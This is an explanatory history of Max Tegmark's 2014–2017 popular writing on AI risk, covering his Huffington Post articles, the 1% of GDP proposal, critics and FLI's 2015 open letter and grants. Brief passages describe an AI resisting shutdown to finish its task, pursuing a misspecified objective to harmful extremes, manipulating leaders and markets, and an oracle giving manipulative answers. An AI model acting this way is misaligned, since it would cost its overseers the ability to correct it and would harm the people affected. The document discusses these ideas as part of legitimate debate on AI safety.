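# Max Tegmark's Huffington Post writing on AI risk, 2014 to 2017

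## The January 2014 article "Humanity in Jeopardy" and its background

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one of the best-known advocates of research into the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2014 and 2017, he and his colleagues at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit he co-founded, wrote short articles for general readers on AI, nuclear weapons and other technologies that could do harm on a very large scale. Many appeared on the contributor pages of the Huffington Post (now HuffPost), an American news site where outside writers could publish under their own names. Tegmark's article "Humanity in Jeopardy", dated 13 January 2014, was their immediate forerunner and is still available on KurzweilAI, the website of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Three months later, Tegmark made a similar case on the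 Huffington Post with the physicist Stephen Hawking and two other scientists.

### Tegmark's route from cosmology to AI

Tegmark made his name in cosmology with work on how galaxies cluster. Knopf published his book *Our Mathematical Universe* on 7 January 2014, six days before the date of the article. Its main thesis is that the physical world is itself a mathematical structure, rather than just something mathematics describes. This has little to do with AI, but a late chapter discusses the future of humanity and existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

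Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, questioned Tegmark about that chapter in MIRI's interview *Max Tegmark on the mathematical universe*. Muehlhauser doubted that nuclear war could kill everyone. Tegmark answered that a nuclear winter might lower summer temperatures by about 20°C across much of North America, Europe and Asia, and that crop failure, pandemics and armed gangs could then make one another worse in ways nobody had seriously modelled. He thought he only had to raise reasonable doubt about the claim that extinction could not follow, not prove that it would. This puts the burden of proof on whoever is unworried, as the January article also does.

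The interview also helps explain why Tegmark, a research physicist, would write short pieces for a news site. He said the scientists he knew who rejected the argument about dangerous AI had never been interested enough to learn it, and did not dispute particular steps in it. His remedy was publicity, and he wanted to "make more people who understand xrisks [existential risks] into opinion leaders".

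Tegmark founded FLI in March 2014, two months after the article, with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, the launch event took place at MIT on 24 May, with the actor Alan Alda as moderator and speakers including the physicist Frank Wilczek, one of Hawking's and Tegmark's co-authors in April. *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015) still called the institute "newly formed" and described its work as bringing AI researchers together with economists and legal scholars. "Humanity in Jeopardy" is therefore Tegmark's own work and predates any position taken by the institute.

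### The Huffington Post's contributor pages

Tegmark had written for the Huffington Post before 2014. *Celebrating Darwin* (Tegmark, 2013), posted there on 12 February 2013, describes a student who feared that an astronomy course would conflict with his religion. It also announced an MIT survey, which found that only 11 percent of Americans belonged to religions that openly reject evolution or the Big Bang.

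Posts like this one were written by outside contributors on an open blogging platform, separate from the work of the site's newsroom. AP's *HuffPost shutting down contributor section* reported that the platform dated from 2005 and that more than 100,000 people used it before it closed. In 2014, though, not quite anyone could post. The Write Life's *How to Write for The Huffington Post* (2014), a guide for freelance writers, advised them to pitch to a section editor, ask an existing blogger for help, or send in a near-final draft of under 1,000 words. The guide's author got in through a publisher's publicist, on the strength of a new book. Others met the site's founder, Arianna Huffington, at a book signing and followed up by email.

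The site did little editing of approved contributors' work. By mid-2015, about 60,000 of the 100,000 contributors could publish without further review, and the company planned to extend this to everyone it approved, according to Newsonomics' *Arianna Aims for One Million HuffPost Contributors*. It then introduced Athena, a publishing system that let contributors bypass the earlier screening, according to Digiday's *Huffington Post faces a blogger backlash to its contributor play*. The site generally offered contributors exposure instead of pay, an arrangement that CJR's *So now HuffPost decides to pay writers* (2018) condemned for driving down the value of journalism everywhere. Some bloggers sued for a share of the $315 million that AOL had paid for the site in 2011, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

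The lack of pay hardly mattered to a scientist with a salary and a cause, but the audience did. Contributors brought in about 15 percent of the site's traffic, and one blogger told Digiday that readers could not tell which writers were staff. A contributor post therefore gained some of the standing of a large news organisation, often without any of its editors having judged the argument. Later writers who cite "the Huffington Post" as the source of a claim about AI may be citing such a post.

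HuffPost closed its American contributor platform on 18 January 2018. According to Axios' *HuffPost shuts down popular unpaid contributor blog* (2018), editor-in-chief Lydia Polgreen argued that open platforms had come to produce too much noise and false information. She replaced the platform with sections of commissioned writing. The company left old posts online but told contributors they could unpublish their own, according to the email that Search Engine Journal reproduced.

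### Superintelligence, intelligence explosion, singularity

The January article relies on a few ideas that were already decades old. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability at essentially all intellectual tasks. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine better than people at all such tasks would also be better at designing machines, its successor would be better still, and ability might climb very quickly, a process called the intelligence explosion. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Impett quotes both the line and its condition in *Prometheus Wired*.

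Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the singularity, in 1993. He used it for the point after such an explosion beyond which he thought reliable prediction would be impossible. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* divides Vinge's account into three claims that a reader can doubt separately: people will build computers of at least human intelligence, say within a hundred years; those computers will rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence; and the world will then change beyond recognition. A reader can accept the first claim, for example, but deny that the machines will improve themselves quickly.

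### The argument and its earlier version

Much of the January article repeats an argument Tegmark had already made, often in the same words, in *Life As We Know It*, an answer he wrote for Edge.org, a site that collects short essays by scientists and writers. *Life As We Know It* begins with "Spaceship Earth", a vessel with limited supplies, no captain and a crew that neglects its own safety. It then compares future AIs to children, who make their parents proud if they keep their parents' values and horrify them if they become murderers. The reused passage starts after this, with examples of machines beating people at chess, on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 (hence the January article's title) and, by Tegmark's account, at driving in 2012, when Nevada licensed a computer to drive cars.

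Tegmark had "little doubt" that machines can one day beat people at everything. Brains are collections of particles that obey the laws of physics, and no law of physics forbids arranging particles so that they carry out more advanced computations. The point is modest and hard to dispute for anyone who thinks that human intelligence is a physical process. It rules out the belief that intelligence needs something only living tissue can have, but it doesn't show how difficult the better arrangement is to find, or when anyone will find it. Tegmark kept to this argument for years. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he added that engineers need not understand the brain first, just as they built aeroplanes long before anyone built a mechanical bird.

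Tegmark committed himself to very little on timing. He conceded that many experts were sceptical, while Kurzweil expected superhuman machines by a date given as 2030 in the Edge answer and 2045 in the January article. This is one of the few details that differ between the two versions, but it does not affect Tegmark's argument, which requires only some chance of a singularity within his readers' lifetimes.

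From there he adopted Good's reasoning that superhuman machines could rapidly design better ones, so the effects would be "explosive". That conclusion depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series is over within four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). If each redesign instead takes a little longer than the last, because the easy improvements go first, the machines get steadily better without an explosion. Good's argument shows that a feedback loop would exist, but whether it would be explosive depends on how quickly the problems get harder, which Tegmark did not discuss.

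Tegmark then wrote that "whoever or whatever" controlled the technology would soon be the richest and most powerful force on Earth, outwitting financial markets, inventing faster than human researchers and manipulating human leaders. The phrase covers two fears. One is that a company, a government or a single person uses the machines to dominate everyone else. The other is that the machines are in charge, and Tegmark warned that even people who merged with them might find the result closer to a "hostile corporate takeover". These fears call for different remedies, because a machine that obeys its owner perfectly removes the second but makes the first worse. By 2022 he was making this distinction himself, asking listeners to picture their least favourite political leader in command of the best AI. Both fears also assume that one party gets far ahead, since no one could outsmart every market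 if several rivals had machines of similar ability.

Tegmark wrote that a singularity could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. It might solve most human problems, even mortality, and allow life to spread through much of the observable universe, or it might destroy everything people care about. He saw nothing close to a consensus on whether it would come within a lifetime or whether people should work for or against it.

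Edge's *Hey, Let's Spend $400 Billion Researching "The Singularity"*, a sceptical notice on the same site, sided with the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling. Sterling wrote that computer hardware was not racing out of control, that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s, and that a singularity had "no business model" and no powerful group that wanted one. His remark about business has aged worst. By 2022 Tegmark could tell Wiblin and Harris that companies everywhere were building large AI models because there was so much money in them, and he regretted how easy it had turned out to be. Sterling's doubt about self-awareness matters less than it seems to, because the argument about power doesn't require machines to be conscious.

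### One per cent of GDP

At the end of the article, Tegmark wrote that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in our lifetime, a reasonable precaution would be to spend at least 1% of our gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) on studying the issue and deciding what to do.

Tegmark's threshold is low enough that even quite a determined sceptic would meet it. Nielsen separates three claims made by Vinge, and the first can include the time limit of a lifetime. A reader who gives that claim a 22% chance, and each of the others a 22% chance if the one before it is true, still arrives at about 1% for all three.

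Tegmark proposed spending 1% of GDP but did not specify whose. In 2014, 1% of American GDP was about $175 billion, and 1% of world GDP was nearly $800 billion, or about $110 per person. The $400 billion in the sceptics' headline matches neither figure and would be 1% of a $40 trillion economy. In the Edge answer, Tegmark had also estimated that humanity devotes less than a millionth of its resources to guarding against planetary dangers of all kinds. A millionth of world GDP is about $80 million. If he meant world GDP, he was proposing to spend about ten thousand times that on one danger alone.

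Does a 1% chance justify a 1% budget? The two percentages look as though they belong together, but a probability cannot fix a budget without two more numbers. One is the size of the loss if things go badly. The other is how far the money would reduce the chance of their going badly. The expected benefit of the spending is the product of all three:

chance of a singularity × reduction in the chance that it ends badly × size of the loss

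On this simple accounting, the spending is worthwhile if the product exceeds the cost. Suppose the loss equals one year of world GDP and research is certain to prevent a bad outcome and secure a good one. Then a 1% chance justifies spending exactly 1% of GDP, once. Neither assumption is realistic, because the loss Tegmark had in mind is vastly greater than a year's output and no research programme is guaranteed to work.

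More plausible numbers show how much the result depends on the missing terms. If the loss is valued at a hundred years of world GDP, or $8,000 trillion, and research makes a bad ending one percentage point less likely, the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.01 × $8,000 trillion. That is $800 billion, just enough to cover one year of spending at Tegmark's rate. If the spending continued for thirty years, the research would have to reduce the chance of a bad ending by thirty points to break even. If it reduced that chance by only a tenth of a point, even one year of spending would cost ten times the expected benefit. All these cases assume a 1% chance of a singularity.

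A defender of the rule could reply that a century of output greatly understates the loss from extinction, which would also prevent every later generation from existing. That is a fair reply, but the same reasoning would justify spending more than Tegmark asked for, such as 5% or 20% of GDP. It would also support equal sums for preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which Tegmark counted as existential risks too, and a hundred separate dangers at 1% each would use up the entire economy. The money has to be divided according to how much good the next dollar does against each danger.

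Tegmark makes a strong case for spending small sums, but a weak one for the sum he named. Muehlhauser, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, observed in the MIRI interview that humanity seemed to put more effort into researching dung beetles than near-term existential risks. In such a neglected field, the first few million dollars can fund people and questions that nobody has yet supported. The last hundred billion would have to go to researchers who did not exist in 2014, for work on problems that nobody had yet defined. The 1% rule stands up well as a claim that the subject deserved far more money than it was getting, but no derivation supports it as a budget figure.

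### The baby stroller

Tegmark added an analogy that isn't in the Edge answer to make the expense feel ordinary. A parent choosing between a $39.99 baby stroller and a safer one for $49.99 will pay the extra ten dollars, and nobody calls the parent an alarmist for doing so.

The stroller comparison is a good answer to the complaint that a catastrophe is too unlikely to bother with. Parents will pay ten dollars more, a quarter of the cheaper stroller's price, to lower a small chance of something terrible. They do not wait for proof that the cheaper stroller will collapse, and they would think it odd to be asked for an expert consensus first. If people reason this way about one child, it is hard to see why they should reason differently about everyone's children.

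The stroller analogy works less well as support for a particular sum. The parent knows what the extra ten dollars buys, because the safer stroller already exists and has presumably been tested. In 2014 no safer version of superintelligence existed, and the money would have paid for research into whether anyone could make one, with a real possibility of failure. The parent also decides alone and gets the whole benefit, whereas a country that paid for safety research would still face whatever less careful countries and companies chose to build. And the parent can easily spare ten dollars once, while Tegmark's precaution would have cost $110 every year for each person in the world, many of them very poor.

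## The April 2014 article with Hawking, Russell and Wilczek

On 19 April 2014, three months after "Humanity in Jeopardy", the Huffington Post published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, a contributor post by Stephen Hawking, Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek. The title played on *Transcendence*, a film released that weekend in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher who becomes a very powerful computer program. Hawking, the Cambridge physicist known for his work on black holes, was listed first. Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the only one of the four whose field was AI.

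### Origins and the two versions

In *Life 3.0* (2017), Tegmark traced the article to FLI's first meeting, on 15 March 2014, when about thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area gathered at his house. They agreed that the institute's first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream, and Wilczek suggested starting with an opinion article. Tegmark recruited Hawking and Russell, though he did not meet Russell in person until June, in a Paris café.

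The New York Times and many other American newspapers rejected the article, so Tegmark posted it through his own Huffington Post account. The site filed it under Hawking's name, which appears in the page's address. Arianna Huffington emailed to say that she was thrilled to have it and would put it at the top of the site, an endorsement few contributor posts received.

On 1 May The Independent, a British newspaper, ran nearly the same text under a headline that began with Hawking's name and asked whether people were taking AI seriously enough. The byline listed Russell before Tegmark. Later that month, a blog copied the full Huffington Post text under the title *Beware of Super Machines* (2014), so the two versions are easy to compare.

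| Passage | Huffington Post, 19 April | The Independent, 1 May |
|---|---|---|
| The film | "debuts this weekend" | "playing in cinemas" |
| Dismissing intelligent machines | "our worst mistake ever" | "our worst mistake in history" |
| What the aliens send | "a text message" | "a message" |
| Where the research happens | "small non-profit institutes" | "non-profit institutes" |
| Who should think about what to do | "All of us -- not only scientists, industrialists and generals" | "All of us" |

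Most of these changes are tidying, but the last cut removed the only hint of who was making the decisions.

### What the four scientists kept from January

Much of the second half came from Tegmark's January article, including the point about particles, the references to Good and Vinge, and the line about the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The four scientists also reused his list of powers that superhuman machines might have, and added weapons that people cannot even understand.

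The four added several things to Tegmark's earlier case: the film, phone assistants, the promised benefits, autonomous weapons, jobs, the aliens and the list of institutes. They dropped the baby stroller, Kurzweil's dates, the admission that many experts were sceptical, and the proposal to spend 1% of GDP. The GDP figure had been the weakest part of the earlier case, but they put nothing in its place. They ended by telling readers to ask themselves what they could do, without requesting a law, a sum of money or a particular research project.

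### The argument

The article begins with recent progress, citing self-driving cars, the computer that won *Jeopardy!* and the assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. In The Independent's wording, these are "merely symptoms of an IT arms race" driven by unprecedented investment and a maturing body of theory. The four argue that the benefits could be huge, because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and magnifying that intelligence might help to end war, disease and poverty. They write that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

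The meaning of "AI" shifts between these paragraphs. Siri was already AI in the ordinary sense, so "creating AI" must refer to something that did not yet exist, presumably a machine at least as capable as a person. The four never explained this, and a hurried reader could easily think they were warning about Siri.

The article discusses two nearer problems before the distant one. The four wrote that armed forces were considering weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and that the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. This slightly overstates the UN's part. Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty, but Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, had asked countries for a moratorium in 2013. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots lists the article on its website for this passage. For the medium term, the four wrote that AI could bring both great wealth and great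 dislocation, citing *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT.

The four made the same long-term argument that Tegmark had made in January, but they were more careful about the intelligence explosion. They wrote only that an explosive transition "is possible" and that it might not happen as it does in the film.

The April article improved on Tegmark's treatment of control in January, when he had not distinguished the fear of people misusing AI from the fear of AI escaping control. In the April article, the short-term impact of AI "depends on who controls it", and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". Autonomous weapons belong with the short-term problem, because a weapon that does exactly what its owner wants is still dangerous to everyone else. But the division into short and long term is too simple, because who controls AI would matter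 most once people could control a superintelligence.

The four then argued that the experts were not doing everything possible to ensure a good outcome. They compared the situation to receiving word from a superior alien civilisation that it would arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply "OK, call us when you get here" and promise to leave the lights on, they wrote, yet this was more or less how people were treating AI. They said little serious research was going on outside non-profit institutes, and named the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, MIRI and FLI.

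FLI hardly belonged on the list, since it had held its first meeting only five weeks earlier and its launch event was still five weeks away. The biographical notes printed under both versions also omit the four writers' ties to the institutes they recommended. Tegmark had co-founded FLI, and he, Hawking and Russell all sat on the Cambridge centre's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted in an announcement for the university's philosophers. The claim of neglect was still broadly right. Tegmark later wrote that a handful of independent thinkers, most of them not professional AI researchers, had done most of the earlier work, with essentially no support from government funding agencies.

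### From possible to urgent

Machines that outthink people are physically possible, but that doesn't tell us when they might be built, and without some idea of when, nobody can tell whether the matter is urgent. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, offered a comparison with birds landing on branches later that year in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Birds do this all the time, so no law of physics forbids it, but engineers had been building winged machines for over a century before they got one to do the same. More computing power alone would not have been enough, because they first had to work out the mathematics of stalling.

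The April article gives no forecast for superhuman machines, only a remark that "the coming decades" will probably outdo recent achievements. In its analogy, however, the aliens announce that they will arrive in "a few decades", so a reader who accepts the analogy also accepts, perhaps without noticing, a timetable for which the article gives no argument.

Tegmark gave a better defence in *Life 3.0*. He argued that the safety problems might take decades to solve, so people should start on them before they know when human-level AI will arrive. At an FLI conference in January 2015, the median estimate among AI researchers was that it would arrive by 2055, though some guessed hundreds of years. If there is an even chance of human-level AI by 2055 and the safety research takes thirty years, research that starts in 2025 has an even chance of finishing too late. Starting in 2014 would lower that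 risk, but not remove it, because the research would finish in 2044.

People who accept an invitation from FLI are not a neutral sample, but the argument doesn't depend on their estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. Even if the chance of human-level AI within thirty years is only one in ten, thirty years of research begun today would have a one-in-ten chance of finishing too late. This is a good reason to begin, though it doesn't determine how much to spend.

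### Aliens and machines that people build

Aliens would arrive with purposes that nobody on Earth helped form, whereas people design computers, decide what they are for and can switch them off. Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar objection in *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014). He thought the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy", because it rests on the assumption that a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will.

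The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *The Myth of AI* (2014), objected to the picture of AI as a creature. He imagined cheap, printable drones that kill people. He argued that society should find a way to keep the drones from doing harm, whether teenagers, terrorists or a computer program send them out, and that worrying about the program distracts people from this political problem.

Russell had the best reply to Etzioni, and it doesn't depend on a machine having a will of its own. Designers give a system an objective, and the system looks for the actions that best achieve it. According to Russell (2022) in *If We Succeed*, the trouble is that objectives are difficult to specify completely and correctly. He had explained in a comment on Lanier's talk that if the objective covers only some of the things a system can affect, the system will often push the rest to extreme values.

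A program might run a factory for maximum profit with an objective that ignores the river outside. If dumping waste in the river saves one cent a tonne, the program's best plan is to dump all of it, even though nobody designed it to pollute. A more capable program would find more savings of this kind. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system would also try to keep itself running, because it cannot complete its task once someone has switched it off.

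The reply to Lanier is only partial. Controls on killer drones are worth having no matter who sends the drones. But a machine that could out-manipulate leaders and outsmart markets would do its damage through people and money, which no society can put out of the machine's reach.

Unlike people waiting for aliens, people who build a machine can influence what arrives. But they have to learn how before the machine is running, so the objection is an argument for early research. The analogy illustrates the neglect fairly, but it misrepresents the danger by making AI look like an invasion, when Russell worried about people giving a very capable machine the wrong instructions.

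### Reception

Tegmark credited the front-page placement with a wave of media coverage that lasted for the rest of 2014, but that May a writer for The Atlantic remarked on how little notice the first version had drawn. Bloggers picked it up quickly, including Wei in *We should take Skynet seriously*, but the surviving press reports fit The Atlantic's account better. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* and io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* all gave The Independent as their source, and io9's headline uses The Independent's wording rather than the Huffington Post's.

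These headlines credited Hawking and changed the claims he had signed. The four had written that dismissing intelligent machines as science fiction might be our worst mistake. In the io9 headline, the mistake was AI itself. TechRadar's headline put Siri in control, although the four had mentioned Siri only as a sign of progress.

Scientific American later described Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk as all responding to an initiative by Tegmark. But Musk's best-known warning of 2014 came more directly from Nick Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended in a tweet that August. By Tegmark's account, the tweet brought Musk to FLI's attention.

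Readers who already followed the debate about AI risk welcomed the article's signatures more than its text. In online discussion, one said the article contained too little argument to change the mind of anyone who wasn't already concerned. Another replied that six paragraphs for a general audience could hardly offer more than an appeal to authority. Several regretted that the article had appeared among the Huffington Post's celebrity gossip. Russell's name impressed them most, and one reader who gave little weight to physicists outside their field was startled to see him among the signatories.

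Critics had a point about whose authority counted. Impett observes that science popularisers are nearly always physicists, and that the AI safety movement did not develop among engineers in machine-learning laboratories. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek fit that description, but Russell does not. The 2009 edition of his textbook covered the intelligence explosion, and according to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, published in August 2026, he had been calling AI both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s. The article's argument still had missing steps, but Russell's signature gave readers a reason to look for them.

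### Researchers who called the fear premature

In his November 2014 article for Robohub, Brooks called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress, could help a machine pick out pictures of cats but gave it no real idea of what a cat is, and no intentions. Brooks's own Roomba could not tell a person from any other obstacle. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years might produce AI with the intentionality of a lizard.

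Brooks also cited Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's study of 95 predictions of human-level AI. They found no difference between expert and amateur predictions, and a strong tendency to put the event 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year of the prediction. Brooks concluded that everyone was guessing, which would include his own estimate that it would most likely take centuries.

Tegmark met Brooks at a birthday party that December, and Brooks told him he was 100% sure that human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. Tegmark asked by email whether he meant 99%. "No wimpy 99%", Brooks answered. Tegmark's case for starting research needed only a 1% chance that Brooks was wrong. Brooks's confidence also looks misplaced now. In August 2026, Air Mail wrote that computers seem to have met Alan Turing's old standard for human-level intelligence, which is that people cannot tell the machine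 is a machine.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had a more practical objection. In Splinter's early 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no realistic path from the software of the day to machines that "turn evil". He compared working on the problem to working on overpopulation on Mars, which might matter in hundreds of years but nobody could usefully tackle now. He worried more about job losses, which had also worried the four scientists. Tegmark later wrote that Ng did care about AI safety, and put short-term problems first because he expected human-level AI to take longer.

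The objection about evil AI does not apply to the April article, which does not mention evil. In his 2015 answer for Edge, Tegmark agreed that AI is not intrinsically malevolent, and pointed out that people who build a hydroelectric dam over an anthill don't hate ants. Ng's doubt that anyone could do useful work so early is harder to dismiss, because the dangerous machines might have little in common with the software of 2015. Russell answered that even fairly unintelligent systems need objectives that match what people want if they are to work in human surroundings. Researchers could therefore begin with existing programs.

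## Posts on AI safety research and nuclear weapons, 2015 and 2016

From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to work out what safety research could begin straight away. According to Conn's *2015* (2015), the institute's review of the year, about 80 people came, including leading AI researchers, company executives and experts in economics, law and ethics. The organisers invited no reporters and would not release a full attendance list, because they wanted researchers to speak freely.

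### The open letter and its readers

The conference led to a short open letter and a longer document on research priorities. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". FLI explained both words in its call for grant proposals, which Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reproduces in part. AI is beneficial if it is good for society, and robust if those benefits are guaranteed, meaning "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". FLI called this a significant expansion of the field, which had until then studied techniques without regard to their purpose.

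Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed by the end. More than 6,000 people had signed by the summer. Signing didn't require much commitment, since even a researcher who expected superintelligence in three hundred years, or never, could support research into making AI more reliable.

In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to both documents, said the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems. A mortgage lender's program, for instance, might dig so far into an applicant's data that it broke privacy law. Selman wanted to be sure that systems with broad goals would not reach them in ways nobody had anticipated. The mortgage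 example is a small-scale version of Russell's worry about badly specified objectives. Selman said superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us" and that a few people could look into it.

He also doubted that a machine could improve itself explosively, because more computing power does not bring a proportionate gain in ability. If every extra variable in a problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables. Some problems don't grow this way, but Good's argument works only if the important ones are among them.

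Popular Science attacked CNET and BBC News for presenting the letter as a warning of doom. Neither had quoted anyone who worked on it, and both relied on familiar remarks by Musk and Hawking, who are not AI researchers. Viktoriya Krakovna of FLI was also alarmed by the coverage, and said the institute had wanted to show that AI researchers were responsible people. The magazine was right about the headlines but went too far in accusing journalists of lying. On 15 January, Musk announced that he was giving FLI $10 million for research, and spoke of outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. The magazine soon had to add an update conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

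### The grants

Tegmark reported on the grant competition in short notices on FLI's site. He wrote in *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) that about 300 applicants had asked for a total of about $100 million, and that reviewers had invited the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July he announced in *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) that 37 teams, roughly one applicant in eight, would get about $7 million over three years.

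Musk's donation covered $6 million of this. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had recently made AI risk one of its priorities, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Its money also got round a condition that Musk's donation be paid out at $2 million a year for three years. Under that condition, any project lasting only one or two years would have left some of the later money unspent.

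The 1% rule of January 2014 would have meant nearly $800 billion a year if applied to the whole world, more than a hundred thousand times the total of these grants.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* describes the winning projects. One, led by Owain Evans, was about how a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Existing algorithms relied on the assumption that people always choose the best way to get what they want. If a man means to finish his tax return but watches television every evening instead, such an algorithm will infer that he prefers television to avoiding a fine. Evans's team planned to include procrastination and other lapses in the model, so that the machine could distinguish a person's goals from his failures to pursue them.

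Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main professional association for AI, wanted systems to cope with what he called "unknown unknowns", features of the world that their designers had not anticipated. An ordinary planning program gives each possible outcome a probability and a value, then picks the action with the highest average value. The program can go badly wrong when its list leaves out an important outcome. Dietterich's system would first rule out actions that might be unsafe, then choose the best of the rest, and ask a person for help when it met something unfamiliar.

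Both projects put Russell's answer to Andrew Ng into practice, because they dealt with faults in existing systems. Open Philanthropy thought the grant's biggest risk was that the research might not help.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the competition overall, but had some complaints. It found significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's summary of the reviews had led it to expect. FLI had also told finalists that requests for under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may be part of why applicants from leading institutions withdrew some strong proposals between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the withdrawals might help explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. That under-representation now looks like the most serious weakness, since deep learning became the basis of nearly all the leading AI systems.

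### From warning to "beneficial AI"

In April 2014, Tegmark and his co-authors told the public that the experts were not doing enough. Nine months later, FLI was asking those experts to sign a letter and apply for grants, and it addressed them quite differently. In the grants announcement, Jaan Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is acceleration and the next is steering, a comparison that includes no call to slow down.

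This was a sensible way to recruit people, and it worked. But it left unclear how dangerous the supporters of "beneficial AI" thought AI was. FLI could still ask for a prohibition. In July 2015 it published a second open letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. More than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed it, including Oren Etzioni, who had objected firmly to fears of machines with a will of their own.

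Tegmark was now worried about Hollywood too. In the grants announcement, which came out the same week as the film *Terminator Genisys*, he said the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". This is a reasonable complaint, because people who picture a robot with a gun will look for malice and metal bodies, and Russell's problem can arise without either. But FLI used the film's release to publicize its own news, much as the four scientists had used *Transcendence*. The complaint also had little effect on the headlines. One report that quoted it, reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, was titled *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

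### Who wrote the Huffington Post articles

Conn credits five of the institute's 2015 Huffington Post articles to Meia Chita-Tegmark and two to herself. She lists none by Max Tegmark, and no Huffington Post article on AI signed by him is known from 2015 or 2016. His AI writing from these years appeared on Edge.org and on FLI's site. In *The Future of AI* (Tegmark, 2016), for example, he reported on FLI's site that a recurrent theme of a New York University symposium was optimism about both the pace of progress and what AI could do for the world.

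Max Tegmark shares a surname with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, which makes it easy to credit him with her work. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Meia Chita-Tegmark*, she recalls being the only person in the group with a social science background when it began. One of her first AI posts fits that background, since it dealt with public perceptions of AI and what they meant for AI risk and research, according to Galef's *April 2015 Newsletter* (2015).

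Her post on SciFoo, an informal annual gathering of about 200 people at Google's headquarters, mostly reports what others said. In HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* (2015), she describes a session at which five speakers, including her husband, had five minutes each. Tegmark used his to introduce FLI and the open letter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued the sceptical side. He pointed out that image-recognition programs still mistook wavy patterns for starfish and that nobody knew how to give a machine common sense, and he concluded that general AI was at least 20 to 40 years away.

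Bostrom thought that an intelligence explosion would very likely follow human-level AI. He said that people tended to either expect to solve any problems along the way or think control was impossible. Both views give people an excuse to do nothing. Bostrom suggested that the problem might be difficult but solvable, which any grant programme has to assume.

The discussion afterwards went further into the technical problem than the April 2014 article had. The panel thought that an oracle, a machine that only answers questions, could give manipulative answers once it began to model the people questioning it, although people generally consider oracles safe because they take no other action. The panel also thought that whether one AI would dominate or many would coexist depended on how quickly an AI could improve itself. In 2014, Tegmark had assumed that one party would get far ahead.

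The new tone is clearest in Chita-Tegmark's December post on the Nobel Week Dialogue, which FLI republished as *What's so exciting about AI?* (Chita-Tegmark, 2015). She mentioned that speakers had raised concerns, but set these aside "in the celebratory spirit of the Nobel Prize". She presented even Russell as an enthusiast who hoped for systems that could gather everything known in a field and work out what its experts agree on.

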